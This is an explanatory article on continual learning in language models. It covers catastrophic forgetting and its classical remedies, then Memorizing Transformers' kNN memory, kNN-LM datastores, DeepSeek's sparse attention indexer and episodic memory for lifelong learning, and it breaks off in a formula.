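# Memorizing Transformers and external key-value memory as a route to continual learning

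## Why do neural networks forget, and why might a memory outside the weights help?

Continual learning, also called lifelong learning, is learning from a stream of changing data or tasks while keeping earlier abilities. People do this routinely, but artificial neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, do it badly. Training a network on something new tends to damage its earlier abilities. Researchers have worked on the problem since the late 1980s, mostly by changing how the network trains. Another approach leaves the trained network unchanged and gives it a separate memory to write to and read from. One example is the Memorizing Transformer, a language model that saves internal records of the text it has read and looks them up later.

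### Weights and attention

A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers called weights. A language model takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the next token. During training, a program compares the prediction with the token that came next and computes a loss, a number that measures the error. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which the error grows for each weight, and moves every weight a small step the other way. Repeating these steps over an enormous amount of text produces a working model, and developers then usually freeze the weights. A chatbot may still seem to remember its user from one week to the next, even though their chats have not changed its weights. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news outlet Transformer (named after a type of network), this is because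 software has saved notes on earlier chats in a separate database.

Most language models are transformers, networks that alternate two kinds of layer. In an attention layer, the weights turn each token into three vectors (lists of numbers), called its query, its key and its value. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, and returns a blend of their values in which the best matches count most:

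$$o_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\exp(k_i\cdot q_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(k_j\cdot q_t/\sqrt{d})}\;v_i$$

Here $q_t$ is the query, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2025) compares this to a traveller's memory of seeing the Eiffel Tower in Paris. "Paris" is the key, the tower is the value, and a rough reminder of the key is enough to bring back the value.

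"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" shows that feed-forward layers do a lookup similar to attention, except that their keys and values are rows of weights. A transformer therefore already has two kinds of memory. Attention stores new keys and values in a cache without any training, but the software normally discards the cache once the model has finished its answer. The feed-forward layers keep their keys and values from one answer to the next, but only training can change them.

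### One weight, two tasks

A network with two weights, $w$ and $v$, is enough to show how training on a new task can overwrite what the weights stored from an old one. Both weights start at zero. On task A only $w$ is active, so the output is $w$, and the right answer is 1. On task B both are active, so the output is $w+v$, and the right answer is −1. Training on A raises $w$ to 1. Training on B then starts with an output of 1, which is 2 too high. Both weights contribute equally to that error, so gradient descent lowers each by 1, ending at $w=0$ and $v=-1$. The network now gets B right but A wrong. Setting $w=1$ and $v=-2$ would have solved both tasks, but training on B alone doesn't lead there because B's data contain no information about A.

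Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain that the weights that matter for task A change to meet the objectives of task B. They add that this happens when a network learns the tasks in sequence, but not when training mixes data from all of them, since the weights can then settle on values that suit every task.

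Freezing both weights after task A would have prevented the loss, but it would also have prevented any learning of B. The ability to keep old knowledge is usually called stability, and the ability to take in new knowledge is called plasticity. Improving one tends to reduce the other, and the classical remedies are three ways to improve one while losing less of the other.

### Penalties, replay and expansion

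Kirkpatrick and colleagues, then at DeepMind, proposed the best-known penalty, elastic weight consolidation. While the network learns task B, a spring ties each weight to its value after task A, and the spring is stiffer for weights that mattered more to A:

$$\text{total loss}=L_B+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(x_i-a_i)^2$$

Here $L_B$ is the loss on B, $x_i$ is the present value of weight $i$, $a_i$ is its value when task A ended, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. $F_i$, the Fisher information, estimates how steeply A's loss rises when that weight moves. In the two-weight example, $F$ is positive for $w$ and zero for $v$, so $w$ stays at 1, $v$ moves freely to −2, and the network solves both tasks. An equal penalty on both weights could leave the network at $w=0.5$ and $v=-0.5$, wrong on both A and B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw a similar pattern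 in a network that learned to classify handwritten digits under one scrambling of the pixels after another. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier scramblings. A uniform penalty restricted the weights too much for it to learn new ones well. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned a long series with only a modest rise in errors.

They also tried the penalty on Atari video games, a standard test for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes an environment and acts in it according to a policy, the rule that sets what it does in each situation. The agent receives a number called reward for how well it does, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. The agents rotated through ten games, and the top score of 10 meant human level or better on all of them. Agents trained without the penalty never scored above 1,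 while agents trained with it learned to play several games. These agents also kept a buffer of recent experience and a few separate parameters for each game, so their performance did not come from the penalty alone.

Replay mixes old data in with the new. In the example, showing the network a few cases of A while it trains on B is enough to bring it to $w=1$ and $v=-2$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought replay impractical for many tasks, because the store of old data would have to grow with the number of tasks. Language models can get around this by generating text that resembles their own training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a tiny model four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000. With ordinary training, accuracy on each old task collapsed. The forgetting disappeared when, before each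 new task, they had a frozen copy of the model generate examples of the old tasks, then trained on those along with the new data.

Expansion adds new parameters for new tasks and leaves the old ones alone, so the network keeps growing. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite the lack of extra capacity as an advantage of their penalty. A popular related method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small set of add-on weights over a frozen base model. This saves resources but does not reliably protect old abilities. In one of Marek and colleagues' tests, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on narrower data) and forgot more. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train a billion-parameter model on sequences of tasks, and its scores on earlier tasks fell by 76 to 89 points.

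### How much language models still forget

The training of commercial models typically causes smaller losses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost thirty models before and after a stage of further training, on twelve public benchmarks. Gains on some questions can hide losses on others in an average score, so they counted the questions that a model answered correctly before and wrongly after, minus the number that lucky guessing would explain. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. It was worst for questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models generally forgot less. Some models did badly, including a family trained heavily on narrow coding data, although part of its loss came from answering with a number where the test required a letter.

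Harmon and colleagues looked at one stage of training at a time, while Kim and colleagues used streams of five to fifteen tasks, each with new labels. With plain fine-tuning, average accuracy ended at 11%, against 96% for models trained on all the tasks together. The team then froze everything except the output head, the last layer, which turns internal vectors into predictions. Retraining the head raised accuracy to 75%. For models trained with replay or distillation (matching the outputs of an earlier model), it closed 96 to 99% of the gap. Most of the knowledge that seemed lost was still in the network, but the head no longer turned it into correct predictions. This helps diagnose forgetting more than cure it, because retraining the head used training data from the old tasks. It also didn't recover everything. On one dataset of relations between named things, a gap of about 44 points remained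 after plain fine-tuning and retraining the head.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the two kinds of loss happen at different speeds. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on text that lacked half of those expansions. The models soon stopped producing the missing forms. But when a missing form appeared in the input, the models' internal vectors still represented it as equivalent to its surviving synonyms, and this lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps. The time to the first change was inversely proportional to the learning rate (the size of each training step). The time to the second was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate, which is what slow random drift of the weights would produce.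 The team saw a similar gap in a model that had learned two languages and was then trained on one.

Researchers disagree about whether a network must lose something old to learn something new. Marek and colleagues say it need not, provided that training includes a signal to preserve old outputs and the network has spare capacity. When they fine-tuned two small models on Spanish, the one previously trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter improved without losing its English, while the one trained on 17,000 was close to full and had to give up one language for the other. When they taught a billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, penalizing changes to its outputs on self-generated text removed almost all of the forgetting. Kim and colleagues are less hopeful. They found that, inside the network, the settings that kept more of the old tasks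 gained less from the new ones in all 150 combinations of model and measure they tried (an average correlation of −0.74). They warn that some of that correlation is built in, because their two scores share a term with opposite signs. Marek and colleagues worked mostly with models of under 50 million parameters and a single new task. A long stream of tasks may use up spare capacity that one new task does not, but neither set of experiments tests this directly.

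### Four places to put new knowledge

All three remedies put new knowledge into weights, either existing or added. It could instead go in the prompt, in stored activations or in an external text store.

The simplest memory outside the weights is the prompt. Through attention, a model can use anything in its prompt immediately, without training, and some models now accept a million tokens or more. But long prompts take a lot of computation to process, and the survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) notes that models use information at some positions better than at others. The contents also have to be supplied again in every new session.

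Activations are the vectors that a network computes while it runs, including the keys and values of attention. Some methods, including the Memorizing Transformer, save activations instead of discarding them, so that the model can consult them later without rereading the text. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu et al., 2026), a survey of memory in language models, rates such methods strong on continuity and efficiency but weak on provenance, correction and deletion, because each entry is a vector and not a statement that a person could read.

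An external text store holds notes, documents or database records in ordinary language. A search program picks out what seems relevant and adds it to the prompt. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this makes the store and the prompt hard to separate in practice. People can read, correct and delete what is in the store. Its usefulness depends on what it contains and on whether the search finds the relevant entries.

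Knowledge in the weights is available for every input without a search, but Han and colleagues find it the hardest to audit or remove. Memory layers, which are large tables of trainable keys and values inside a network, also count as weights because their contents have to be learned through training. Han and colleagues group cached activations with the weights, while *MemOS* (2025), a design for an operating system that manages a model's memory, puts them in a separate class. For forgetting, the distinction that matters is whether storing something new changes the weights. Here, an external memory is any store of text or activations outside the weights that a model can write to and read from while in use.

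If the weights are frozen and new knowledge goes into an external memory, it doesn't overwrite old knowledge. Harmon and colleagues also list retrieval among the promising ways to prevent forgetting, because it makes a model rely less on what its weights hold. In the two-weight example, no gradient reaches $w$ during task B, so the network keeps its values from task A, $w=1$ and $v=0$, and a table stores the answer −1 for task B's input.

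That protects the weights, but it protects the model's answers only as long as the lookup works. If a question from task A matches B's entry, the network gives the wrong answer even though $w$ has not changed, and if a question from B fails to match, the entry doesn't help. Both mistakes become more likely as the table fills. Zhong and colleagues calculate that in the simplest kind of associative memory, which adds all its pairs together in one matrix, the noise in a lookup relative to the signal grows as $N/d$, where $N$ is the number of stored pairs and $d$ is the length of a key. With the exponential in the attention formula, the key length needed for accurate recall grows only with the square of the logarithm of $N$, instead of with $N$ itself. But their calculation assumes random keys, and passages on the same subject probably produce keys that are much more alike. The entry for task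 B also records only a single answer to a single input, and a frozen network can generalize from it only with the abilities it already has.

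## How does a Memorizing Transformer store and retrieve what it has read?

In *Memorizing Transformers*, Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022) designed a language model to take in new information by reading it, without changing its weights. A transformer normally discards its keys and values, but here one layer saves them in a table as the model reads. Each time the model predicts a token, that layer searches the table for the k stored keys most similar to a query, a method called kNN (k nearest neighbours) lookup.

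### The cache that came before

The Memorizing Transformer extends the design in *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019). Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. To limit this computation, earlier researchers cut long texts into segments of a few hundred tokens and trained on each segment alone. A model trained this way can't connect a name in one segment with the same name in the segment before, and it predicts the first few words of every segment with almost no context.

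Dai and colleagues saved the hidden states of the previous segment (the vectors that each layer passes to the next) and let the tokens of the new segment attend to them. Training treats the saved states as fixed, because the gradient stops at the start of the current segment. Transformers of the time usually labelled each token with its position in the segment, which would have given the third tokens of the old and new segments the same label. So the team encoded the distance between two tokens instead. Reusing the saved states also made the model up to 1,800 times faster in evaluation than one that recomputed its context for every prediction.

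Even with a cache of one segment, information can travel further. Layer 5 in the current segment draws on layer 4 in the previous segment, which drew on layer 3 in the segment before that. The maximum reach is roughly the number of layers times the segment length, or about 25,000 tokens for 12 layers and segments of 2,048 tokens. But a detail from that far back arrives only if every layer along the way has passed it on, and it arrives mixed with other information from those layers. A Memorizing Transformer instead retrieves the original entry directly, however old it is.

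### Reading, storing and looking up

Wu and colleagues' standard model has 12 layers. Each attention layer has 8 heads, which are separate attention computations that run side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values. In layer 9, every head also has a memory. The program splits a document into segments of 512 tokens and feeds them to the model in order, from beginning to end, where ordinary training would shuffle them. For each token, each head in layer 9 then goes through these steps:

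1. It computes a query, a key and a value, as in any attention layer.
2. It attends to the nearby text in the usual way. The result is $V_{\text{local}}$.
3. It compares the same query with the keys in its memory and retrieves the 32 entries that match best.
4. It applies the softmax (the exponential weighting in the attention formula) to those 32 scores alone and blends the 32 values accordingly. The result is $V_{\text{memory}}$.
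5. It mixes the two results with a gate $g$:

$$V=g\,V_{\text{memory}}+(1-g)\,V_{\text{local}},\qquad g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b}}$$

Training sets the number $b$ separately for each head, and the formula on the right turns it into a gate between 0 and 1. After the model processes the whole segment, the program appends the segment's keys and values to the memory, dropping the oldest entries if the memory is full. The program empties the memory at the start of each document.

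Restricting the softmax to 32 entries saves computation and keeps a large number of poor matches from diluting the weight of a good one. Suppose one relevant entry has a score of 5 and 100,000 irrelevant entries have a score of 0. Under ordinary attention, the relevant entry gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5+100{,}000)$, or about 0.15%. If it is retrieved with 31 entries that score 0, its weight rises to $e^5/(e^5+31)$, or about 83%. This benefit depends on the search finding the relevant entry. Wu and colleagues used an approximate search, which is much faster than an exact one and returns about 90% of the true best matches.

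Some of the simplifications matter for a memory meant to take in new knowledge. The gate doesn't depend on the token, so a head that relies on memory to complete an unusual name relies on it just as heavily to predict the next comma. Wu and colleagues note that a token-dependent gate would be easy to add. In training, most heads came to use the memory almost exclusively. The 32 weights always add up to 1, so the head blends in something from memory even when nothing there is relevant. The lookup also ignores how long ago the model read each entry. If a document defines a term on page 2 and corrects the definition on page 40, the lookup itself doesn't favour the correction.

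### A lookup in numbers

Take a head whose queries and keys have only two components, and let the current query be (1, 0). The lookup retrieves two entries with keys (0.90, 0.44) and (0.10, 0.99), which score 0.9 and 0.1 against the query. Their values are 10 and 0. The softmax gives the first entry a weight of

$$\frac{e^{0.9}}{e^{0.9}+e^{0.1}}=\frac{2.46}{2.46+1.11}\approx 0.69$$

so the memory returns 0.69 × 10 + 0.31 × 0, or about 6.9. If training has set $b$ to 1, the gate is about 0.73. With a local result of 2, the head's output is 0.73 × 6.9 + 0.27 × 2, or about 5.6. A head with $b=-1$ would have a gate of 0.27 and an output of about 3.3 from the same two results.

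The example leaves out the scaling factor that attention applies to its scores, which determines how much of the weight goes to the best match. If both scores were ten times larger, nearly all the weight would go to the first entry and the memory would return almost exactly 10.

Real entries are much bigger. In Wu and colleagues' model, each of the 8 heads stores a key and a value with 128 components each, so one token takes up 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers. Their largest memory holds 262,144 tokens, or about 537 million numbers for a single layer and a single document. That is more than twice the number of weights in their smallest model, which has about 200 million. At two bytes per number, the memory occupies about a gigabyte, while the same text stored as plain English characters would need roughly a megabyte. Storing keys and values saves time because the model never has to reread the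 text, but it takes about a thousand times the space.

### Why old entries go stale

As in Transformer-XL, no gradient flows into the memory. Every key and value depends on the weights, so training through the memory would require recomputing all of its entries with the current weights at every step. For a full memory of 262,144 tokens, that means reprocessing 512 old segments for each new one. Wu and colleagues instead reuse the vectors as the model first computed them.

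Storing keys causes a problem called staleness during training. Each segment is one training step, and each step changes the weights, so the queries are computed with newer weights than the stored keys they are compared with. With segments of 512 tokens, the oldest entries are 16 training steps old in a memory of 8,192 tokens and 512 steps old in a memory of 262,144 tokens.

Wu and colleagues normalize keys and queries by rescaling them all to the same length. Without this, if training made keys longer over time, recent entries would score higher just because their keys were longer. Normalization can't correct a change of direction. The two keys in the worked example already have a length of 1. Suppose further training changes the weights so that the same token now produces the query (0.6, 0.8), also of length 1. The stored keys are unchanged, but their scores are now 0.89 and 0.85, and the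 memory returns about 5.1 instead of 6.9. The lookup still finds the relevant entry intact, but that entry has lost most of its advantage over the irrelevant one.

Training from scratch with a large memory sometimes gave worse results than training with a small memory first and enlarging it afterwards. The team suspects staleness but did not isolate it as the cause. A model can adapt to modest staleness by adjusting its queries. A frozen model doesn't have the problem, because the same weights write and read the entries, but the problem returns whenever developers train the model again and keep the old memory. The survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) lists this kind of shift among the limits on memory-augmented models over time.

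### How much the memory improved prediction

Wu and colleagues measured their models mainly by perplexity, the standard score for how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_t\Big)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. For example, if the model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually occur, its perplexity on them is 4.

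"Memorizing Transformers" trained and tested models on five collections of long documents: mathematics papers from arXiv, old books (PG-19), web pages of at least 4,096 tokens (C4), code from GitHub, and formal proofs written for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. Each GitHub document combines all the files in a repository, and each Isabelle document combines the files of a theory, ordered so that a lemma comes before the proofs that use it.

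| Local context | Cache | Memory | Maths papers | Books | Web pages | Code | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | none | none | 3.29 | 13.71 | 17.20 | 3.05 | 3.09 |
| 512 | 512 | none | 2.67 | 12.34 | 15.38 | 2.26 | 2.46 |
| 512 | 512 | 8,192 | 2.37 | 11.93 | 14.04 | 2.03 | 2.08 |
| 512 | 512 | 65,000 | 2.31 | 11.62 | 14.04 | 1.87 | 2.06 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | none | 2.42 | 11.88 | 14.03 | 2.10 | 2.16 |
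| 2,048 | 2,048 | 65,000 | 2.26 | 11.37 | 13.64 | 1.80 | 1.99 |

Adding a memory lowered perplexity on all five collections. The short-context model with a memory of 8,192 tokens outperformed the long-context model without memory on mathematics, code and proofs, and roughly matched it on books and web pages. This makes sense if the memory mostly helps with exact repetition, since code and proofs repeat names exactly more often than novels do. Enlarging the memory to 65,000 tokens helped most with code and not at all with web pages at the shorter context, probably because few web pages are that long.

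Wu and colleagues were surprised that a model with 512 tokens of local context and 1,536 in memory did almost as well as a model with 2,048 tokens of local context, and sometimes better. Both models can attend to 2,048 tokens, but the one without memory attends to them from every layer and backpropagates gradients through all of them, while the one with memory can reach most of them from only one layer and without gradients. The team concluded that the lower layers don't necessarily need access to distant text, and that backpropagating through the memory matters less than one might expect.

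*Memorizing Transformers* tests memories larger than 65,000 tokens only on the mathematics papers. Training with large memories from scratch had caused trouble, so the paper starts with models trained with smaller memories and trains them with larger ones for another 20,000 steps. Perplexity fell from 2.37 with 8,192 tokens to 2.26 with 262,144. The gain was steady but small for 32 times the memory, since the first 8,192 tokens had lowered perplexity from 2.67 to 2.37. Few of the mathematics papers are longer than 262,144 tokens, so the experiment couldn't have shown gains beyond that size.

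Wu and colleagues compared models of up to 8 billion parameters on the same papers, with and without a memory of 8,192 tokens, and the benefit held as the models grew. A model with memory could match the perplexity of an ordinary transformer with five times as many parameters. This result covers only next-token prediction in one kind of text, which is full of symbols defined earlier in the same document, though it is often repeated as a general equivalence. The paper doesn't compare models with memory to larger ordinary transformers on questions whose answers are not in the document, where extra parameters would be expected to help and a memory of the document would not.

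For anyone who already has a trained model, the more useful result is that memory can be added later. Wu and colleagues added memory to a one-billion-parameter model trained without it, then continued training. After 20,000 steps, about 4% of the original training, the model had closed 85% of the performance gap with a model trained with memory from the start, and after 100,000 steps it had closed the gap completely.

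Ablations in "Memorizing Transformers", which change one part of the design at a time, suggest that the exact settings matter little. Putting the memory in the middle of the 12-layer stack worked slightly better than putting it near the input or the output. Retrieving 128 or 256 entries was hardly better than retrieving 32, and adding a second memory layer didn't help further. Results differed much less between random seeds than between models with and without memory.

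### What the lookups found

To see what the model uses its memory for, which average perplexity doesn't show, Wu and colleagues compared its loss on each token of a randomly chosen mathematics paper, using memories of 8,192 and about 32,000 tokens. Most of the improvement with the larger memory came from a small share of tokens that became much easier to predict. These were mainly rare words, such as proper names, citations and function names, that first appeared too far back to be in the local context. Some other tokens became harder to predict. The team tentatively suggests that the extra entries pushed a relevant one out of the best matches, so the model no longer retrieved it even though it was still in memory.

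The clearest examples of useful lookups came from Isabelle. When the model had to predict the name of a lemma about Markov's inequality, for instance, the search returned part of the lemma's statement from earlier in the text. Wu and colleagues checked ten predictions of lemma names by hand. In eight, the search had found the body of the right lemma, and in the other two it had found text close by. This is good evidence that attention can locate a definition by its content across tens of thousands of tokens, but ten cases are too few to show how often it does. The result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about one half to well over 90%. The model in this check also differed from the standard one in having two memory layers of 32,000 tokens each.

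### From reading one document to continual learning

Wu and colleagues hoped that models could acquire new knowledge immediately, by reading. Their experiments show that a model reading a long document can use names and definitions from much earlier in it, which makes the rest of the document easier to predict. The experiments don't establish that a model can go on learning this way, though later readers often take them as proof that it can.

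The memory was cleared after each document, so a lookup only had to find the right entry within a single paper, book or repository, where most entries concern the same subject and each name usually has one meaning. If a model kept its memory for months, the same symbol might mean something different in each of a hundred papers. Wu and colleagues present the ease of emptying the memory as an advantage for private or copyrighted text, but emptying it also meant that they never had to deal with interference between documents.

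The model's weights were still being updated while it learned to use its memory. The standard models trained with memory for 500,000 steps (100,000 on the small Isabelle collection), and the model that had memory added later needed thousands of steps. After this training, a developer could freeze the weights and the model could still store new documents. The results don't show how well a model that learned to use its memory on mathematics papers would use it on other kinds of text, such as medical records.

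A test of continual learning would give the model one body of material, then others, and then check what it had kept from the first. Wu and colleagues ran no such test. The result for their design is partly predictable, because the memory drops its oldest entries first, however useful they are. A memory of 262,144 tokens holds about two novels, so after reading a third, the model would have no entries left from the first. It would have forgotten that book without any catastrophic forgetting in its weights, which would not have changed.

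### kNN attention in the age of million-token prompts

In 2022, a memory of 262,144 tokens reached much further back than an ordinary prompt could. *LiteTopK* (2026) reports that context windows of a million tokens have become increasingly common in production. A model with such a window can attend to several novels at once without a separate memory, which removes much of the original reason for adding one to a 512-token context. But full attention over a million tokens takes a lot of computation, so developers have reduced it by building something very like a kNN lookup into the attention layers.

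The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its version in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). For each new token, a small component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token, and attention then uses only the 2,048 entries with the highest scores. In a prompt of 128K tokens (131,072), that is one entry in 64. The score of earlier token $s$ for current token $t$ is

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\max(0,\;q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$

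where $j$ runs over the indexer's own heads. The queries $q_{t,j}$ and keys $k_s$ belong to the indexer and are cheaper to compare than those of the main attention, and the weights $w_{t,j}$ depend on the current token. A Memorizing Transformer searches with the same queries and keys that it uses for attention, so it has no separate search component to train. DeepSeek had to teach its indexer what to look for. The company began with a finished model, froze everything but the indexer, and trained the indexer for 1,000 steps to imitate the distribution of full attention. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model for another 15,000 steps, on about 944 billion tokens.

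DeepSeek's model with selection performed about as well as its predecessor with full attention. DeepSeek saw no substantial decline on standard benchmarks, and the two models had similar ratings in a public arena where users vote between answers. On one independent test of reasoning over long texts, the version with selection scored four points higher. Wu and colleagues had shown that a trained model could learn to use a lookup in addition to its normal attention. DeepSeek's comparison goes further because it tests selection as a replacement for full attention in a large commercial model. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) lists three models from the GLM-5 family that use the same mechanism.

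DeepSeek's next series, V4, has a window of one million tokens and resembles a Memorizing Transformer in more ways. As *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026) explains, some layers compress each group of neighbouring tokens into one entry, then select the best entries for each query and add uncompressed entries for the most recent tokens. Hugging Face's guide to the models, *DeepSeek-V4*, gives the compression ratio as four tokens to one. The technical notes *DeepSeek V4 Pro* list 1,024 selected entries and a local window of 128 tokens for the larger model. Like a Memorizing Transformer, V4 combines nearby text with distant matches, but it puts both into one softmax, so the balance between them can change from token to token. It also adds a trained term to the softmax's denominator, which lets a head's weights add up to nearly zero. The head can then take almost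 nothing from the context when nothing there is useful, which a memory head with a fixed gate can't do. V4 normalizes queries and entries too, but it does so to keep scores from growing out of control, not because of staleness.

Searching now takes a large share of the computation. Attention over a fixed number of entries takes the same amount of work however long the text is, but DeepSeek's indexer still has to score every earlier token. The indexer's total work therefore grows with the square of the length, separately in each layer, as *IndexCache* (2026) notes. In the tests in *Multi-layer Indexer*, the indexer took up most of the time for generating a token at long context. Approximate search is one way to reduce this work. *ParisKV* (2026) calls it a standard building block for retrieving cached keys and values. Four years earlier, Wu and colleagues had accepted a search that found 90%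 of the best matches.

Storage also remains a constraint. In the *Multi-layer Indexer* experiments, one server could hold only six requests at a time at 128K tokens each, or two at 195K. *CateKV* (2026) contrasts systems that evict entries that seem unimportant, which saves space but loses those entries permanently, with systems that keep everything and fetch what they need, which takes more storage and time. Some systems of the second kind move most of the cache from the graphics processor's scarce memory to the computer's main memory. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running models, describes doing this for V4, since each step uses only a small fraction of the compressed entries. In its tests, generation slowed only from 199 tokens per second at 4,000 tokens of context to 180 at 900,000.

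A model with a bigger window may still make poor use of what is in it. *Memory in Large Language Models* warns that attention becomes diluted as the context grows and that models underuse material in the middle. Selecting a few thousand entries should reduce dilution, as it did in the example with 100,000 irrelevant entries, but only if the indexer picks the right ones. DeepSeek trained its indexer to imitate full attention, so the indexer may well overlook the same material that full attention does.

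For continual learning, the main limitation of the long window is that its contents disappear at the end, as they did in Wu and colleagues' experiments. DeepSeek describes efficient long contexts as a foundation for exploring online learning, but that is a hope for later work, and V4 doesn't do it. V4's software can save keys and values on disk, but it uses them to avoid recomputing text at the start of a prompt that matches an earlier one. The model can't search them for something it read in another conversation. *Knowledge Capsules* (2026) is closer to what Wu and colleagues had in mind. It converts outside knowledge into key-value entries and inserts them directly into a model's attention, so the model can draw on material that was never in its prompt.

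## How can such a memory be kept and extended over a model's lifetime?

Wu and colleagues cleared the model's memory after every document. Keeping it for the model's lifetime creates new problems. The memory keeps growing, further training may change the weights that produced its entries, and the developer will eventually want to replace the model. Researchers have built several kinds of lasting memory, and so far each handles some of these problems better than others.

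### A datastore of what came next

kNN-LM, a predecessor of the Memorizing Transformer, had a memory that was never emptied. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Generalization through Memorization*. They gave a trained language model a datastore, a large table of key-value entries built by running the model over a body of text. Each entry describes one position in the text. The key is a vector of 1,024 numbers that the model computes from the words up to that position, and the value is the token that came next.

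To predict a token, the model computes the same kind of vector for the current text and finds the 1,024 nearest keys. It turns their distances into probabilities and mixes these with its own prediction:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,v_i=y}e^{-d_i}}{\sum_i e^{-d_i}},\qquad p(y)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y)$$

Here $d_i$ is the squared distance to the $i$-th key, $v_i$ is the token stored with it, and $\lambda$ is a number the developer sets. A Memorizing Transformer feeds what it retrieves into a middle layer, so the layers above must be trained to use it, while kNN-LM needs no training because it only averages two finished predictions.

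One test passage describes a singer's first role, "as Micaela in Bizet's", and the next word is "Carmen". The model alone gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167. Suppose the search returned three entries, at distances 1, 2 and 3, with the next words "Carmen", "opera" and "Carmen". The exponentials of the negative distances are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, so the datastore's probability for "Carmen" is 0.418/0.553, or about 0.755. With $\lambda=0.25$, the final probability is 0.25 × 0.755 + 0.75 × 0.167, or about 0.31. In the real test, the datastore's probability was 0.624, which gives a final probability of 0.28.

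A fixed $\lambda$ hurts predictions when the right token is not among the retrieved entries. The datastore then gives that token a probability of zero, so the mixture removes a quarter of the probability the model had given it. For text unlike the training data, the best $\lambda$ was 0.65, which removes almost two thirds.

Even so, Khandelwal and colleagues found that giving a model a datastore of text lowered its perplexity more than training on the same text did. Their model had 247 million weights and reached a perplexity of 19.59 after training on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. The same design trained on about 3 billion tokens reached 15.17, while the first model reached 13.73 with those 3 billion tokens as its datastore. A network that small may not have room for the details of 3 billion tokens, so a larger one might have narrowed the difference.

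The datastore helped even when it held only text from the model's own training, lowering perplexity on a standard Wikipedia benchmark from 18.65 to 16.12. Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a network until it could predict every token of that text perfectly. Mixing this network's predictions with the original model's improved perplexity on held-out text by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore. They suspect that memorizing text in the weights makes a model worse at giving similar contexts similar vectors, whereas a datastore can hold the details without changing those vectors.

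The test most relevant to continual learning evaluated a model trained on Wikipedia on a collection of books. Its perplexity was 34.84 without a datastore and 20.47 with one made from other books in the collection. A model trained on the books themselves reached 11.89, so the datastore closed about 63% of the gap without changing the weights. A developer could keep one datastore per subject and attach whichever one is needed. But these tests used one datastore at a time, with $\lambda$ tuned for the text in question. They don't show what happens when one datastore holds years of mixed material, or how the model would choose among dozens of datastores.

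A datastore also grows by one entry for every token. Khandelwal and colleagues compressed each key to 64 bytes, but their largest datastore still takes roughly 180 gigabytes. *MLP Memory* (2025) puts the storage at 40 terabytes for 5 billion tokens, about 8,000 bytes per token, and instead trains a 4-gigabyte network to imitate the lookups. *Memory Decoder* (2025) and its successor, *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026), do much the same with a small transformer that reads the text alongside the frozen model and predicts the distribution the search would have returned. Replacing the datastore with a network removes the search and most of the storage, but it puts the knowledge back in trained weights, so adding a document means training again, with the usual risk of forgetting.

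### Learning a stream of tasks from stored examples

Predicting the next word of a book is a narrow test of learning. *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning* (de Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues, 2019) reports the kind of continual-learning test that Wu and colleagues left out. Its model was based on BERT, a transformer with 110 million weights that Google had trained to represent text. The model learned to classify texts from five datasets, one after another: news articles, encyclopedia articles, questions from a web forum, and two sets of reviews. It saw each dataset's 115,000 training examples once, with no marker between datasets.

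An episodic memory, a store of particular past experiences, kept the text and correct label of each example. A second, frozen copy of BERT computed the keys. The system used the memory in two ways. During training, it drew 100 stored examples at random after every 10,000 new ones and took one gradient step on them. This is replay, but only at a rate of 1%. At test time, it retrieved the 32 stored examples most similar to the text in question and briefly trained a copy of the model on them:

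$$W'=\arg\min_{\tilde W}\;\Big[c\,\lVert\tilde W-W\rVert^2-\frac{1}{32}\sum_{k=1}^{32}\ln p(y_k\mid x_k;\tilde W)\Big]$$

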